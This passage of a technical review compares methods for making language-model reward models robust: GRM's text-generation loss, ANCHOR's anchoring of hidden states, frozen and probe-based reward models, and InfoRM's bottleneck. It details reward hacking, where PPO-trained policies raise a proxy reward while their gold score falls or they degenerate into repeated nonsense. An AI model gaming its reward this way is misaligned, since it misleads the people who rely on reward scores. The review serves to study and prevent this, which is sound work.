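The average rises in every row, and by 10 points for Mistral with 40,000 pairs. More than half of that increase comes from Reasoning, where scores seem erratic. Both GRM models scored higher on it with 40,000 pairs than with 400,000, and label smoothing alone raised the plain Mistral model from 57.9 to 79.7. Chat Hard scores rise much less, by 2 to 4 points, but they rise in all four rows.

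Whether GRM helps can also depend on the text loss. With a linear head and 40,000 pairs, using DPO without a reference model as the text loss lowered the Gemma average from 64.5 to 61.7.

In a larger test, Yang and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 700,000 pairs and released the resulting model on Hugging Face. It averaged 87.0 on RewardBench. FsfairX, a published reward model with the same starting point and training data but no text loss, averaged 84.7. Yang and colleagues did not test models above 10 billion parameters.

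### Best-of-n, PPO and noisy labels

To test resistance to reward hacking, Yang and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter gold model label 20,000 pairs and trained reward models on those labels. Each reward model then picked the best of up to 405 responses to each of 1,000 held-out prompts. With 7-billion-parameter reward models, the gold model's average score for the chosen responses rose by 1.5 for GRM and by 0.5 for the plain model.

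The difference was clearer in PPO training, with gemma-2B-it as the policy. With the plain reward models and the other baselines, the policy's gold score began to fall early in training while the reward model's score kept rising. With GRM, both scores rose. These runs had no KL penalty, which made reward hacking easier than in ordinary practice.

GPT-4o compared a policy trained against GRM with one trained against the plain reward model on 100 prompts. It preferred the GRM-trained policy 68% of the time and the other 27% of the time. With Mistral reward models, the figures were 73% and 21%.

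In one printed example, a beginner asks how to get a kite into the air. The policy trained against the plain reward model describes the conversation instead of answering. The policy trained against the lowest score from three reward models repeats nonsense words. The GRM-trained policy gives a neatly formatted guide, which Yang and colleagues call more informative, although it wrongly tells the beginner to make sure the kite is attached to a sturdy pole. As with EPPO, the win rates do not correct for length, so they may overrate long responses like this one.

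In a further test, Yang and colleagues reversed a random 25% of the training labels. Most of the other reward models became easier to exploit, while GRM's gold score still rose above 1.0 and did not fall much afterwards. Random reversals are fairly mild noise because they favour no particular feature. If annotators tend to choose the longer answer when unsure, their mistakes consistently favour length, and a reward model can learn that preference. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic noise may not match real noise.

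The gold model is a bigger limitation. Its developers had trained it on all of Unified-Feedback, as in the best-of-n test of NormBT, so it may share biases with the reward models it is used to evaluate. GRM also does better in the GPT-4o comparisons and the accuracy tests, which don't depend on the gold model.

### Later comparisons and uses

*Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed later comparison. The paper's own method, SMORM, also puts a second head on the reward model's hidden states, but this head predicts ratings of attributes such as correctness and verbosity instead of text.

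They found GRM less robust than Yang and colleagues had. They trained the reward models on Skywork's pairs and took prompts from Unified-Feedback. With gemma-2B-it, the gold score of GRM's best-of-n picks fell as n increased, although the gold score rose under PPO. With Mistral-7B, GRM showed no clear sign of reward hacking but did worse than SMORM.

In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, GRM's gold score under PPO rose quickly and then declined, even when the training pairs and prompts both came from Unified-Feedback. Yang and colleagues had reported a steady rise. The labels may explain the difference. Yang and colleagues trained on the gold model's own labels, while Zhang and colleagues describe their pairs only as a sample from the dataset. If Zhang and colleagues kept the original labels, it was harder for their reward models to match the gold model.

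GPT-4o preferred policies trained with SMORM to those trained with GRM in 66% to 70% of comparisons, and to those trained with the plain reward model in 71% to 76%. GRM's policies therefore did better against SMORM's than the plain reward model's did. SMORM also learns from attribute ratings that GRM is not trained on, so this is not an equal comparison of the two penalties.

Zhang and colleagues also argue that text prediction and reward modelling conflict, which makes GRM unstable. They varied the weight of the text loss from 0.01 to 10, and GRM's RewardBench average ranged from about 45 to 65, always below the plain model's. Three of their four weights were 0.1 or more, and Yang and colleagues had already found that 0.1 was too high. The poor result at 0.01 is harder to dismiss, since that is the recommended setting. In the original experiments on 40,000 pairs, however, GRM with this weight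 and the default head scored 66.8 and the plain model 64.5. Zhang and colleagues' main RewardBench table has nearly the same figures, but they copied them from the original paper, so the table isn't a replication.

Other researchers have also used GRM. *GRAM* (2025) compares its own reward model with other methods, including the SFT penalty. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) trains a policy with GRPO using rewards from GRM-llama-3B, apparently one of the released GRM models.

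### What the penalty does to drift

Yang and colleagues did not measure how far the hidden states moved. Their penalty doesn't measure it either, because rotating every hidden state along with both heads, as in the router example, would leave the loss unchanged. The SFT loss also moves the hidden states itself. The starting model does not predict the chosen responses perfectly, so the loss starts changing the states at the first step, even before reward training has moved them. Le and colleagues' distance penalty, by contrast, is zero at the start and grows only as the states move.

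The text-generation loss favours features that help predict the chosen responses, including features of their style. To predict a response full of bullet points, for example, a model has to represent that it is writing bullet points. GRM may therefore preserve simple features that correlate with reward as well as useful ones, and the reward head can rely on either.

Cheng and colleagues found that such imitation may be harmful. They compared reward models built from LLaMA-7B with ones built from Alpaca-7B, which is LLaMA after further training on responses written by GPT-3. The Alpaca versions were less accurate on general preferences and lost that accuracy faster when training moved on to a specific field. Cheng and colleagues suspect that Alpaca had overfitted to GPT-3's responses. In GRM, the imitation happens during reward training and has a small weight, so the harm should be smaller.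 Using pretraining text instead would avoid this particular problem.

The released GRM models still seem to depend on style. Zhang and colleagues list the models' scores on RM-Bench. The 8-billion-parameter model gets 83.5% of the easy pairs right but 48.6% of the hard ones, where the wrong answer is more elaborate. A 3-billion-parameter version gets 89.9% of the easy pairs right and 44.0% of the hard ones. Guessing would score 50%. The list doesn't include a model trained without the text loss from the same starting point and on the same data, so it is unclear whether the text loss reduced or increased this dependence.

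It is also unclear how GRM compares with NormBT or the distance penalty, because neither Xie and colleagues nor Le and colleagues tested GRM.

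## Anchoring the final layer to a frozen copy of the model

Le and colleagues' method, Representation Anchoring (ANCHOR), directly penalises movement of the hidden states, which GRM's text loss restrains only indirectly. It keeps a frozen copy of the starting model and adds a term to the reward model's loss that grows as the reward model's hidden states move away from the copy's. Le and colleagues also measured how far the states moved. They experimented only on reward models and did not train a policy against any of them.

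### Learning from a weaker model's labels

Le and colleagues work on weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a small model labels the training data for a larger one. Researchers use this setting as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Le and colleagues split the training pairs of each preference dataset in half and trained a small reward model, the teacher, on the original labels of one half. The teacher then relabelled the other half, and a larger model, the student, learned only from the teacher's labels.

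Each of these labels is a probability q that the first response is better. If the student's own probability is p, its loss on the pair is

L_weak = −q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p).

As with label smoothing, the loss on a pair is lowest at a finite margin, which here is the teacher's margin. A student that minimised this loss on every text would score responses exactly as the teacher does, so a student can outperform the teacher only by failing to copy some of the teacher's mistakes.

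Le and colleagues then tested each student on other datasets without further training. Three datasets concern helpfulness (Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three concern harmlessness (Anthropic Harmless, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL), and students transferred only within a category. Datasets in the same category still differ considerably. Chosen responses average 389 tokens in HelpSteer3 and 56 in Anthropic Helpful. Anthropic Helpful's labels are simple human choices, HelpSteer3's are graded judgements from several annotators, and UltraFeedback's come from GPT-4 ratings.

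Within each category, however, length predicts the labels in the same direction across datasets. The chosen response is longer in 56% to 59% of the helpfulness pairs and in 34% to 43% of the harmlessness pairs. A student that learned from HelpSteer3 to prefer long answers would therefore still do somewhat better on UltraFeedback because of that preference. These tests measure transfer in general and cannot show whether ANCHOR makes a reward model rely less on length.

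### The penalty and its size

For one response of T tokens, with d coordinates in each hidden state, the anchoring term is

D(x, y) = (1 / dT) Σ ‖h_t − h_t,start‖²,

where the sum runs over the response's tokens, h_t is the reward model's final-layer hidden state at token t, and h_t,start is the frozen copy's. Prompt tokens do not count. The loss on a pair is

L = L_weak + λ [D(x, y₁) + D(x, y₂)].

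Suppose a response has two tokens and the hidden states have two coordinates. The frozen copy's states are (0, 1) and (1, 0), and training has moved the reward model's to (0, 1.2) and (1.3, 0.4). The differences are (0, 0.2) and (0.3, 0.4), with squared lengths of 0.04 and 0.25. Their sum, 0.29, divided by 2 × 2 gives D = 0.0725. If D is 0.0275 for the other response, the two values add up to 0.1, and multiplying by the recommended λ of 0.0001 gives a penalty of 0.00001.

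That is tiny, and it would stay small in a real model. If training changed every coordinate of every response token by 1, the penalty on a pair would be 0.0002. By comparison, the preference loss on a pair with q = 0.8 would be 0.50 even if the student copied the teacher perfectly.

Even a very weak penalty can matter when several solutions have the same main loss. In the two-input example from Kumar and colleagues' linear model, any head weight and feature weight whose product is 1 fit the training data perfectly. Full fine-tuning ended with a head weight of 0.89 and a feature weight of 1.13, and predicted 0.63 instead of 1 for the unfamiliar input. Adding an anchoring penalty on the training inputs, however small, leaves only one best solution, in which the feature weight returns to 0.71, the head weight is 1.41 and the unfamiliar prediction is correct. A smaller λ only makes the model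 take longer to reach that solution, although three passes through a dataset may not be enough.

This works because the penalty does not apply to the head. If it also held the head near its random starting weight of 0.1, the head weight would settle at about 0.83 and the model would predict 0.59, which is worse than with no penalty. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) reports a similar effect for a penalty on weight changes, which performed substantially better when it covered only the hidden layer.

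A less obvious weakness of ANCHOR is that its penalty averages over tokens. In a response of 389 tokens, the last token's hidden state has only 1/389 of the weight, though it is usually the reward head's only input and may be the state that reward training changes most. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, further trained two released reward models on 1,000 pairs that favoured harmful advice, and measured the angle between the final-layer states of harmful and sound responses. In the Llama model, the angle at the last token shrank from 27.6° to 3.5°. When they averaged the states over the response tokens first, it shrank only from 28.8° to 22.5°, so the change at the last token would add little to a penalty like ANCHOR's. A control run that trained the model to prefer politer medical advice shrank the last-token angle almost as much, so harmful content was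 not the cause.

### Gains across six datasets

Le and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on labels from a 1-billion-parameter Llama teacher, and Qwen3-8B on labels from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen teacher, with three random seeds for each method. They report four measures:

- weak-to-strong raw gain (WRG), the student's accuracy minus the teacher's on test pairs from the training dataset;
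- absolute out-of-distribution gain (AOG), the same difference on another dataset;
- net transfer score (NTS), which is AOG minus any amount by which the student falls below the teacher on the training dataset;
- performance gap recovered (PGR), the WRG as a share of the gap between the teacher and a large model trained on the original labels.

For example, the Llama teacher trained on HelpSteer3 scored 74.03% on HelpSteer3 and 52.96% on Anthropic Helpful. The ANCHOR student scored 77.60% and 61.15%, a gain of 3.57 points on HelpSteer3 (its WRG) and 8.19 points on Anthropic Helpful (its AOG). Its NTS is also 8.19 because it did not score below the teacher on HelpSteer3. PGR is less useful here because its denominator can be very small. For Qwen on PKU-SafeRLHF, the denominator is only 0.08 points, so ANCHOR's gain of 2.21 points becomes a PGR of about 2,700%.

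The table shows the student's gain over its teacher on each helpfulness dataset, first for ordinary weak-to-strong training and then for ANCHOR.

| Student and training dataset | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 1.71 / 3.57 | 1.46 / 8.19 | 4.80 / 7.93 |
| Llama, Anthropic Helpful | 4.59 / 2.08 | 3.13 / 3.39 | 4.98 / 5.61 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 5.79 / 6.01 | 0.60 / 4.41 | 1.74 / 2.32 |
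| Qwen, HelpSteer3 | −3.06 / 0.33 | −0.04 / −2.61 | 0.17 / 4.69 |
| Qwen, Anthropic Helpful | 5.57 / 8.96 | 0.45 / 2.75 | 5.15 / 5.73 |
| Qwen, UltraFeedback | 3.61 / 3.28 | 1.37 / 3.13 | −0.41 / 0.87 |

Of the two other baselines, one adds a term that encourages confident predictions, so that the student copies fewer of the teacher's errors. The other, SEAM, has the large model write reasons based on a set of principles before the small model chooses each label. SEAM often did well on other datasets but badly on the one it was trained on. After training on HelpSteer3, for instance, its Llama student gained 9.95 points on Anthropic Helpful but fell 15.67 points below the teacher on HelpSteer3.

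ANCHOR is best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons of WRG, AOG and NTS. That count somewhat overstates its advantage, because NTS repeats the AOG result for any student that does at least as well as its teacher, and ANCHOR's students always did. Without NTS, ANCHOR is best or tied in 10 of the 12 comparisons on the training dataset and 13 of the 24 on other datasets. The other 18 of the 41 come from NTS, which penalises SEAM heavily.

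The average improvement over ordinary weak-to-strong training is about 1.1 points on the training dataset and 1.0 on other datasets. The gain on other datasets is also uneven:

| Student | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Qwen | 1.2 | 0.1 |

About two fifths of the total comes from one student, the Llama model trained on HelpSteer3. Le and colleagues chose λ in this setting, using accuracy on HelpSteer3 validation pairs, and ran most of their further experiments in it, so those experiments show how ANCHOR performs in its most favorable setting.

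Small differences in accuracy are weak evidence. HelpSteer3 has only 915 test pairs, so an accuracy near 76% has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Of the 36 standard deviations the paper reports for ANCHOR, each over three seeds, 15 are exactly 0.72 or 0.77, which is surprising for independent runs. Seven of ANCHOR's 36 accuracies also disagree with the gains reported elsewhere in the paper, by up to 0.9 points. These problems are much too small to explain the large gains, such as the 6.7 points on Anthropic Helpful.

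### Other ways of limiting fine-tuning

ANCHOR might work simply because it makes the student change less. Le and colleagues tested this with four controls. Weight interpolation moves the trained weights back toward their starting values, keeping a fraction α of the change. Early stopping keeps the checkpoint that does best on validation pairs from the training dataset.

The third control halved the rank of the low-rank adaptation (LoRA) used to train all the students, from the paper's default of 16 to 8. LoRA freezes the original weights and adds to each weight matrix the product of two thin matrices. At rank 16, a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns gets 131,072 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. The fourth control, L2-SP, adds the squared change in the weights to the loss. The results for Llama trained on HelpSteer3 follow, again as gains over the teacher.

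| Method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Weight interpolation, α = 0.75 | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 |
| Early stopping | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| LoRA rank 8 | 1.49 | 2.86 | 6.14 |
| L2-SP, weight 0.001 | 2.30 | 5.63 | 7.33 |
| L2-SP, weight 0.0001 | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| L2-SP, weight 0.00001 | 2.26 | 6.16 | 7.58 |
| ANCHOR, λ = 0.01 | 2.58 | 5.25 | 6.33 |
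| ANCHOR, λ = 0.001 | 2.69 | 7.10 | 6.69 |
| ANCHOR, λ = 0.0001 | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

Every control improved transfer to both other datasets, so limiting the change clearly helps this student. L2-SP comes closest to ANCHOR and beats it on UltraFeedback, by 9.03 to 7.93. Le and colleagues use the L2-SP weight that gave this result in their main comparison, but the same weight also gave the worst L2-SP result on Anthropic Helpful. With a weight of 0.00001, L2-SP averages 6.87 over the two unfamiliar datasets, against 8.06 for ANCHOR. ANCHOR's lead is modest, and this is the setting that suits it best. Le and colleagues did not run L2-SP in any other setting.

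The two penalties can differ greatly for the same weight change. Suppose training changes one weight by 0.1. If the weight's input is usually 10, the hidden state moves by 1, and if the input is usually 0.1, the hidden state moves by 0.01. The L2-SP penalty is the same in both cases, but the ANCHOR penalty is 10,000 times as large in the first because it squares the movement. However, ANCHOR measures movement only on training texts, whereas L2-SP also discourages weight changes that would affect the hidden state only on unfamiliar texts.

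The weaker controls did not always help. For Qwen trained on HelpSteer3, early stopping and the lower rank both did worse than ordinary training on all three datasets. With weight interpolation, accuracy dropped sharply when less of the update was kept. At α = 0.25, the Llama student's accuracy on HelpSteer3 was 52%, close to guessing. This is probably because the reward head had adapted to the changed hidden states, and interpolation moved those states most of the way back to their starting values.

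In *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) found such controls even less effective in a reward model for generated images. They trained a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model on human preferences between images, then checked whether it could still count objects and judge how they were arranged. LoRA at ranks 8 and 2, and training only the last four layers, preserved slightly more of this ability than full fine-tuning, but gave somewhat lower preference accuracy. Averaging the trained weights with the starting ones did not help. Stopping early would not have helped either, because earlier checkpoints had lost even more of the ability than later ones.

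Su and colleagues preserved most of the ability by training the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether an image matches its description, rather than adding a new reward head. This lowered preference accuracy by about 2 points. The result is consistent with a new head causing some of the damage, although keeping the old output layer also restricts what the model can learn. Su and colleagues preferred instead to add training pairs that show one image with a correct and an incorrect description, so that the model could not succeed by judging the image alone.

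### Drift by layer, and what the hidden states retain

Le and colleagues used CKA and CCA to compare the Llama students trained on HelpSteer3 with the original model, layer by layer. The states changed mainly in the middle and final layers. ANCHOR generally reduced the change, and the strongest anchoring, λ = 0.01, kept the states closer to the original than λ = 0.0001 did. The CKA results are easier to interpret because CCA is unreliable with 4,096 coordinates and only 915 to 2,332 test pairs.

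The student with the least drift was not the most accurate. Accuracy rose on all three datasets each time Le and colleagues lowered λ, down to 0.0001, the smallest value they tried, but it was lower on all three with no penalty. The best λ for this student could therefore be below 0.0001, and a run at 0.00001 would show whether accuracy had started to fall by that point. Le and colleagues conclude that the model needs to move some distance from its starting point, but not as far as it moves without a penalty.

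The layer that changes most during training may not be the one where change does the harm. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* identified the components that mattered most for each task by corrupting their inputs and estimating the effect on the output. The layers that held most of these components were largely not the ones that fine-tuning had changed most. The paper studied ordinary language models, but the same could be true of reward models.

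Le and colleagues tested where to anchor more directly, comparing the usual penalty on the final layer with one on two middle layers, about half and three quarters of the way through the network. With λ = 0.0001, final-layer anchoring was more accurate in eight of nine comparisons. For Llama trained on HelpSteer3, it was 3.8 points more accurate on Anthropic Helpful but 0.3 points less accurate on UltraFeedback. Several other differences were also small. Anchoring the final layer also takes less memory, because training has to store only one layer's states. ANCHOR added about 14% to training time in one measured run. It added no noticeable memory, probably because switching off a LoRA model's added matrices recovers the frozen model, so no second copy has to be stored.

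To find out whether the anchored states contained more useful information, Le and colleagues froze each student and trained a linear probe on its hidden states, using HelpSteer3's original labels. They then tested the probe on all three helpfulness datasets.

| Student | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.07 | 55.06 | 69.33 |
| Confidence term | 70.19 | 58.96 | 70.05 |
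| ANCHOR | 75.19 | 59.95 | 70.25 |

The probe was more accurate on ANCHOR's states than on those from ordinary training, by 4.12, 4.89 and 0.92 points. On the two unfamiliar datasets, the probe, a new head trained with correct labels, was only 0.6 points more accurate on the ordinary student's states than that student's own reward head. Most of the student's weakness therefore came from its hidden states.

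Le and colleagues do not report results for the same probe on the original model's hidden states, so the probe results do not establish that ANCHOR preserved information from pretraining. If the original states scored about 60% on Anthropic Helpful, ordinary training would have removed information that ANCHOR kept, whereas if they scored 55%, ANCHOR would have helped the student learn something new. The confidence term, which has no anchor, also came within 1 point of ANCHOR on both unfamiliar datasets.

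Le and colleagues also had the Llama reward models pick the best of four UltraFeedback responses, where random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The student trained on HelpSteer3 picked the highest-rated response 48.9% of the time with ANCHOR and 45.2% without. ANCHOR improved the students trained on Anthropic Helpful and UltraFeedback by 1.1 and 1.9 percentage points. Choosing among four responses puts little optimization pressure on a reward model, whereas the GRM experiments used up to 405 responses and also tested PPO. Le and colleagues leave reinforcement learning to future work. It is therefore unknown whether ANCHOR makes reward hacking less likely.

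### Failed transfer and the effect of better labels

ANCHOR's clearest failure is the transfer from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful with Qwen. The teacher scored 59.43% on Anthropic Helpful and the ordinary student 59.39%, but the ANCHOR student scored only 56.82%. Stronger anchoring (λ = 0.01) lowered the score to 54.31%, and anchoring the middle layers gave 55.43%. If drift had caused the poor transfer, holding the states closer to the original should have helped. A Qwen model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels scored 58.40%, also below the small teacher, so wrong labels from the teacher were not the main problem either. HelpSteer3 and Anthropic Helpful may reward different things.

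Across all 24 transfers, Le and colleagues compared each student with a large model trained on the test dataset's own original labels. ANCHOR's students were 5.45 points less accurate on average. A second large model, trained on the original labels of the student's training dataset, was 5.22 points less accurate than the first, so the teacher's imperfect labels accounted for only 0.23 points of ANCHOR's gap. For ordinary weak-to-strong training, they accounted for 1.15 points.

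The split shows that most of the difficulty comes from moving between datasets and would remain with perfect labels. Anchoring may still help with that part. Developers usually train reward models on original labels, but Le and colleagues did not train an anchored model on them, so ANCHOR's value for an ordinary reward model is unknown.

ANCHOR may help mainly by making the student less able to copy the teacher's errors. Its average gain was about as large on the training dataset, where its students matched models trained on the original labels, as on unfamiliar datasets. Resistance to wrong labels would explain both gains, whereas preserving features that only unfamiliar data need should help most on unfamiliar datasets. Yang and colleagues similarly found that GRM remained resistant to reward hacking after they reversed a quarter of the training labels.

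A student can also fail without any drift. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a stronger student model on an image classifier's labels for corrupted photographs, which were unlike the classifier's own training data. The student was less accurate than its teacher, the classifier, for 11 of 19 types of corruption. Their proposed method freezes the student's network and trains only a linear classifier, and the experiment with corrupted photographs seems to have done the same. If so, the bad labels alone were enough to cause the failure.

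Le and colleagues say that their experiments do not establish drift as the sole cause of poor transfer. Their datasets differ in prompts, response style, annotation method and what the annotators valued. LoRA also complicates the question, because it already restricts how the weights can change. Full fine-tuning might cause more drift for ANCHOR to prevent, or it might need a different λ.

The frozen copy is also an imperfect target, because anchoring to it would help preserve inherited biases, such as the value differences between Llama and Gemma that *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* reports. ANCHOR also penalizes movement equally in every direction. In the two-coordinate router example, moving the correct answer from (1, 0) to (1, 1), towards "long", adds the same penalty as moving it to (2, 0), towards "answers the question".

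*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) makes the same criticism of squared-distance penalties on image models. It proposes using a sparse autoencoder to identify the model's features, then penalizing the model for adding or removing features but not for strengthening or weakening those it already has. In one example, the fine-tuned model corrected its answer by strengthening its "pirate ship" feature while keeping a weaker "schooner" feature. A reward model trained with a similar penalty could give more weight to relevance and less to length without being penalized for the change.

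### Other anchoring penalties on reward models

*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) had already tried a penalty on the last token's hidden state, without success. The paper generates responses that a reward model scores wrongly and adds them to the training data. To avoid training from scratch, it fine-tuned the existing reward model on the new examples, with and without a penalty on the distance between the model's last-token hidden states and those of a reference model. Both versions preserved the reward model's general accuracy less well than training from scratch.

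The strength of the penalty may explain this. The printed formula gives the distance a weight of 1 and does not divide it by the number of coordinates. If each of 4,096 coordinates changed by 0.1, the distance would be 6.4, while ANCHOR's penalty on a response that changed by the same amount throughout would be 0.000001. (The formula also has the wrong sign, presumably a misprint, so drift would lower the loss.) Anchoring at λ = 0.01 was already too strong for Le and colleagues' students, so this result is little evidence against a much weaker penalty on the last token.

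Two other methods from 2026 limit how a reward model changes without holding its hidden states fixed. *RM-Distiller* (2026) trains a reward model on a larger language model's judgements. Like GRM, it adds a text-generation loss, but this loss is tied to the larger model's output. It moves the hidden states towards values that help imitate the larger model, which may be some distance from their original values.

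*HPSv3++* (2026) updates an image reward model with preferences about a newer image generator's pictures. At each step, it computes one gradient on the new pairs and another on a batch of the old ones. If the two conflict, it removes the part of the new gradient that opposes the old one. For example, if the new gradient is (1, −2) and the old one is (0, 1), the update uses (1, 0). The method does not limit how far the hidden states move, provided that the step does not, to a first approximation, raise the loss on the old pairs. This protects what the model learned from earlier preference data, but it would not directly protect pretrained features that the data never tested, which are the ones ANCHOR is meant to keep.

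## Freezing or compressing the representation instead

Anchoring allows a reward model's hidden states to change a little. Freezing the network prevents drift, because training updates only the head. Compression lets the hidden states change freely but computes the score from a narrow code that can hold only part of their information. All the methods below modify the reward model, except for one later addition to the compression method, which constrains the policy.

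### How much a frozen model can predict

With 400,000 training pairs, the frozen Gemma-2B-it described earlier scored about 64% on Unified-Feedback and trailed the fine-tuned version by 1.7 to 8.3 points on the three test sets. Yang and colleagues conclude that pretrained features alone are not enough to learn preferences.

The experiment supports a narrower conclusion because the head's only input was the last token's final-layer state, which pretraining has shaped for predicting the next word. Information about quality could be easier to extract from earlier layers, from a larger model, or with more informative labels.

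Models that process text and images provide some evidence for the first two possibilities. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, a linear probe on a layer below the last improved with model size on three benchmarks, and it beat a last-layer probe at every size. On one benchmark, full fine-tuning matched the lower-layer probe only at 8 billion parameters and above. On another, fine-tuning was still behind at 32 billion, although that run stopped after 150 of its 400 steps.

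### SparseRM

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SparseRM*, score responses with features from a sparse autoencoder, the tool that Du and colleagues used to compare policy checkpoints. They start from the last token's state at an intermediate layer, the 31st in Gemma-2-9B-it, and build the reward model in three steps:

1. For each feature, they subtract how often it is active on rejected responses from how often it is active on chosen ones. They keep the 128 features with the highest differences and the 128 with the lowest.
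2. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden states. The dot products of a response's hidden state with these directions give 256 numbers.
3. A small network turns the 256 numbers into a score. Its loss falls to zero once the chosen response leads by a set margin.

Training changes only the small network, so SparseRM has 0.13 million trainable weights, compared with 39 to 108 million for the fine-tuned reward models in the same experiments. Liu and colleagues trained every model on about 1,000 labelled examples for each of three tasks: safety, resistance to adversarial prompts ("red-teaming") and truthfulness. SparseRM was the most accurate on truthfulness and beat most of the fine-tuned models on the other two.

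They also varied the input to the small network. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Input to the head | Safety | Red-teaming | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hidden state | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |
| Selected directions (SparseRM) | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
| Random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Activations of the selected features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |

The whole hidden state gives accuracy at least as high as the selected directions do, and random directions come within 3 points. Most of SparseRM's accuracy therefore comes from the frozen model rather than the autoencoder.

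Liu and colleagues argue that the selected directions matter more on unfamiliar responses. They had a policy generate pairs of responses, discarded the pairs that the reward model misranked, and trained the policy on the rest with direct preference optimisation. The policy then preferred the safe response in 79.9% of test pairs with SparseRM as the filter, 78.7% with a filter that used the whole hidden state, and 78.1% with no filter. On the other two tasks, SparseRM beat the whole hidden state by 0.9 and 0.3 points. With about 1,000 test pairs, each safety figure has a standard error of 1.3 points, so these leads are weak evidence for the claim.

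The paper explains the leads by noting that generated and training responses have a higher cosine similarity in the 256 numbers than in the full hidden states. But cosines from different spaces are not comparable. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0. Adding 10 to every coordinate raises it to 0.995 without changing the difference between their scores under a linear head.

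SparseRM shows that frozen features can be enough for a narrow property such as safety, when the test pairs resemble the training pairs. Liu and colleagues did not test general preferences, so their result does not overturn Yang and colleagues' finding about them. Freezing also does not exclude simple features. If most chosen responses in a safety dataset open with an apology, a feature for apologies will easily pass the first step.

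### Multi-Head ProbeRM

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) test general preferences in *Multi-Head ProbeRM*. They train the network as an ordinary reward model on 95,017 pairs before freezing it, so the hidden states of their main model have already drifted. They then attach five linear probes that predict scores from 1 to 5 for accuracy, compliance with instructions, clarity, coverage and fidelity to the context. The reward is the average of the five scores.

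The probes use both the state at the end of the response and the average over its tokens, from six layers. Two larger language models scored 18,800 responses on a rubric of 25 criteria to provide the targets. The reward model doesn't need the rubric once it is trained, which makes it several times faster than judges that write out their reasoning.

One comparison used probes on the original network, without the preference training. The table gives average accuracy over RewardBench 2, RM-Bench, JudgeBench (which tests factual and logical correctness) and a set of teachers' preferences between educational answers.

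| Version | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Preference training, then probes | 66.02 | 68.06 |
| Probes on the original network | 64.68 | 66.00 |
| Preference training only | 61.25 | 62.46 |
| Preference training, then probes on the last layer only | 65.18 | 67.88 |

The frozen original network with probes beats the ordinary reward model by about 3.5 points at both model sizes, the reverse of what Yang and colleagues found. However, the probes learned from detailed scores from much stronger models, while the ordinary reward model learned only which response was preferred. Wang and colleagues did not train the probes on the preference labels or fine-tune the whole network on the detailed scores, so the experiment can't separate the effect of freezing from the effect of better labels.

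It shows that pretrained hidden states contain more information about quality than the frozen Gemma model's 64% accuracy suggests. Some drift is also useful, since preference training before freezing added 1.3 and 2.1 points. Using several layers added less than a point, but that comparison used the network after preference training, which may have moved useful information to the last layer.

Linear probes can also depend heavily on presentation. Wang and colleagues had a language model damage one quality at a time in 200 responses. Damaging clarity lowered the clarity score by 0.93 and the compliance score by 0.86, whereas damaging accuracy lowered the accuracy score by only 0.15. The edits may not have been similarly severe, but if they were, the reward falls much more for an unclear answer than for a wrong one.

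### InfoRM's narrow code

Freezing keeps everything that pretraining put into the hidden states. In *InfoRM*, Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) instead try to discard the information the reward model doesn't need. The same group later proposed the energy-loss penalty EPPO.

InfoRM adds a step between the hidden state and the score. A linear layer turns the hidden state into a mean μ and a spread s for each of up to 128 coordinates. The model samples each coordinate from a normal distribution with that mean and spread, and the sampled values form the code S. A small network computes the score from S alone. The rest of the model trains as usual, and nothing keeps its hidden states near their starting values.

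The method is an information bottleneck, a technique that predates language models. With X for the input and Y for the preference label, the objective is to maximise

I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y).

The first term is the information that the code contains about the preference. The second is any other information it contains about the input, and β sets how strongly that information is penalized. At β = 0 there is no penalty. If β is large enough, every response gets the same code and the reward model predicts preferences no better than chance.

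Neither term is easy to compute, so training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss plus β times the KL divergence of each response's code from a standard normal distribution. For one coordinate, the divergence is

½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²).

A coordinate with μ = 0 and s = 1 for every response adds no penalty and carries no information. For a response with μ = 2 and s = 0.5, the divergence is 2.32, which adds a penalty of 0.23 to the loss when β = 0.1. A coordinate is worth keeping only if it lowers the preference loss by more than the penalty it adds.

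This substitute penalises all information about the input, including the part that predicts the preference. When the bounds are tight, it maximises (1 − β) I(S; Y) − β I(X; S | Y). At β = 0.1, the best value in Miao and colleagues' tests, this differs little from the original objective.

### Results for InfoRM

In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, Miao and colleagues trained a policy with PPO against reward models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. With the plain reward model, the gold score fell late in training while the reward model's own score kept rising. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising, even when the researchers reversed a quarter of the training labels.

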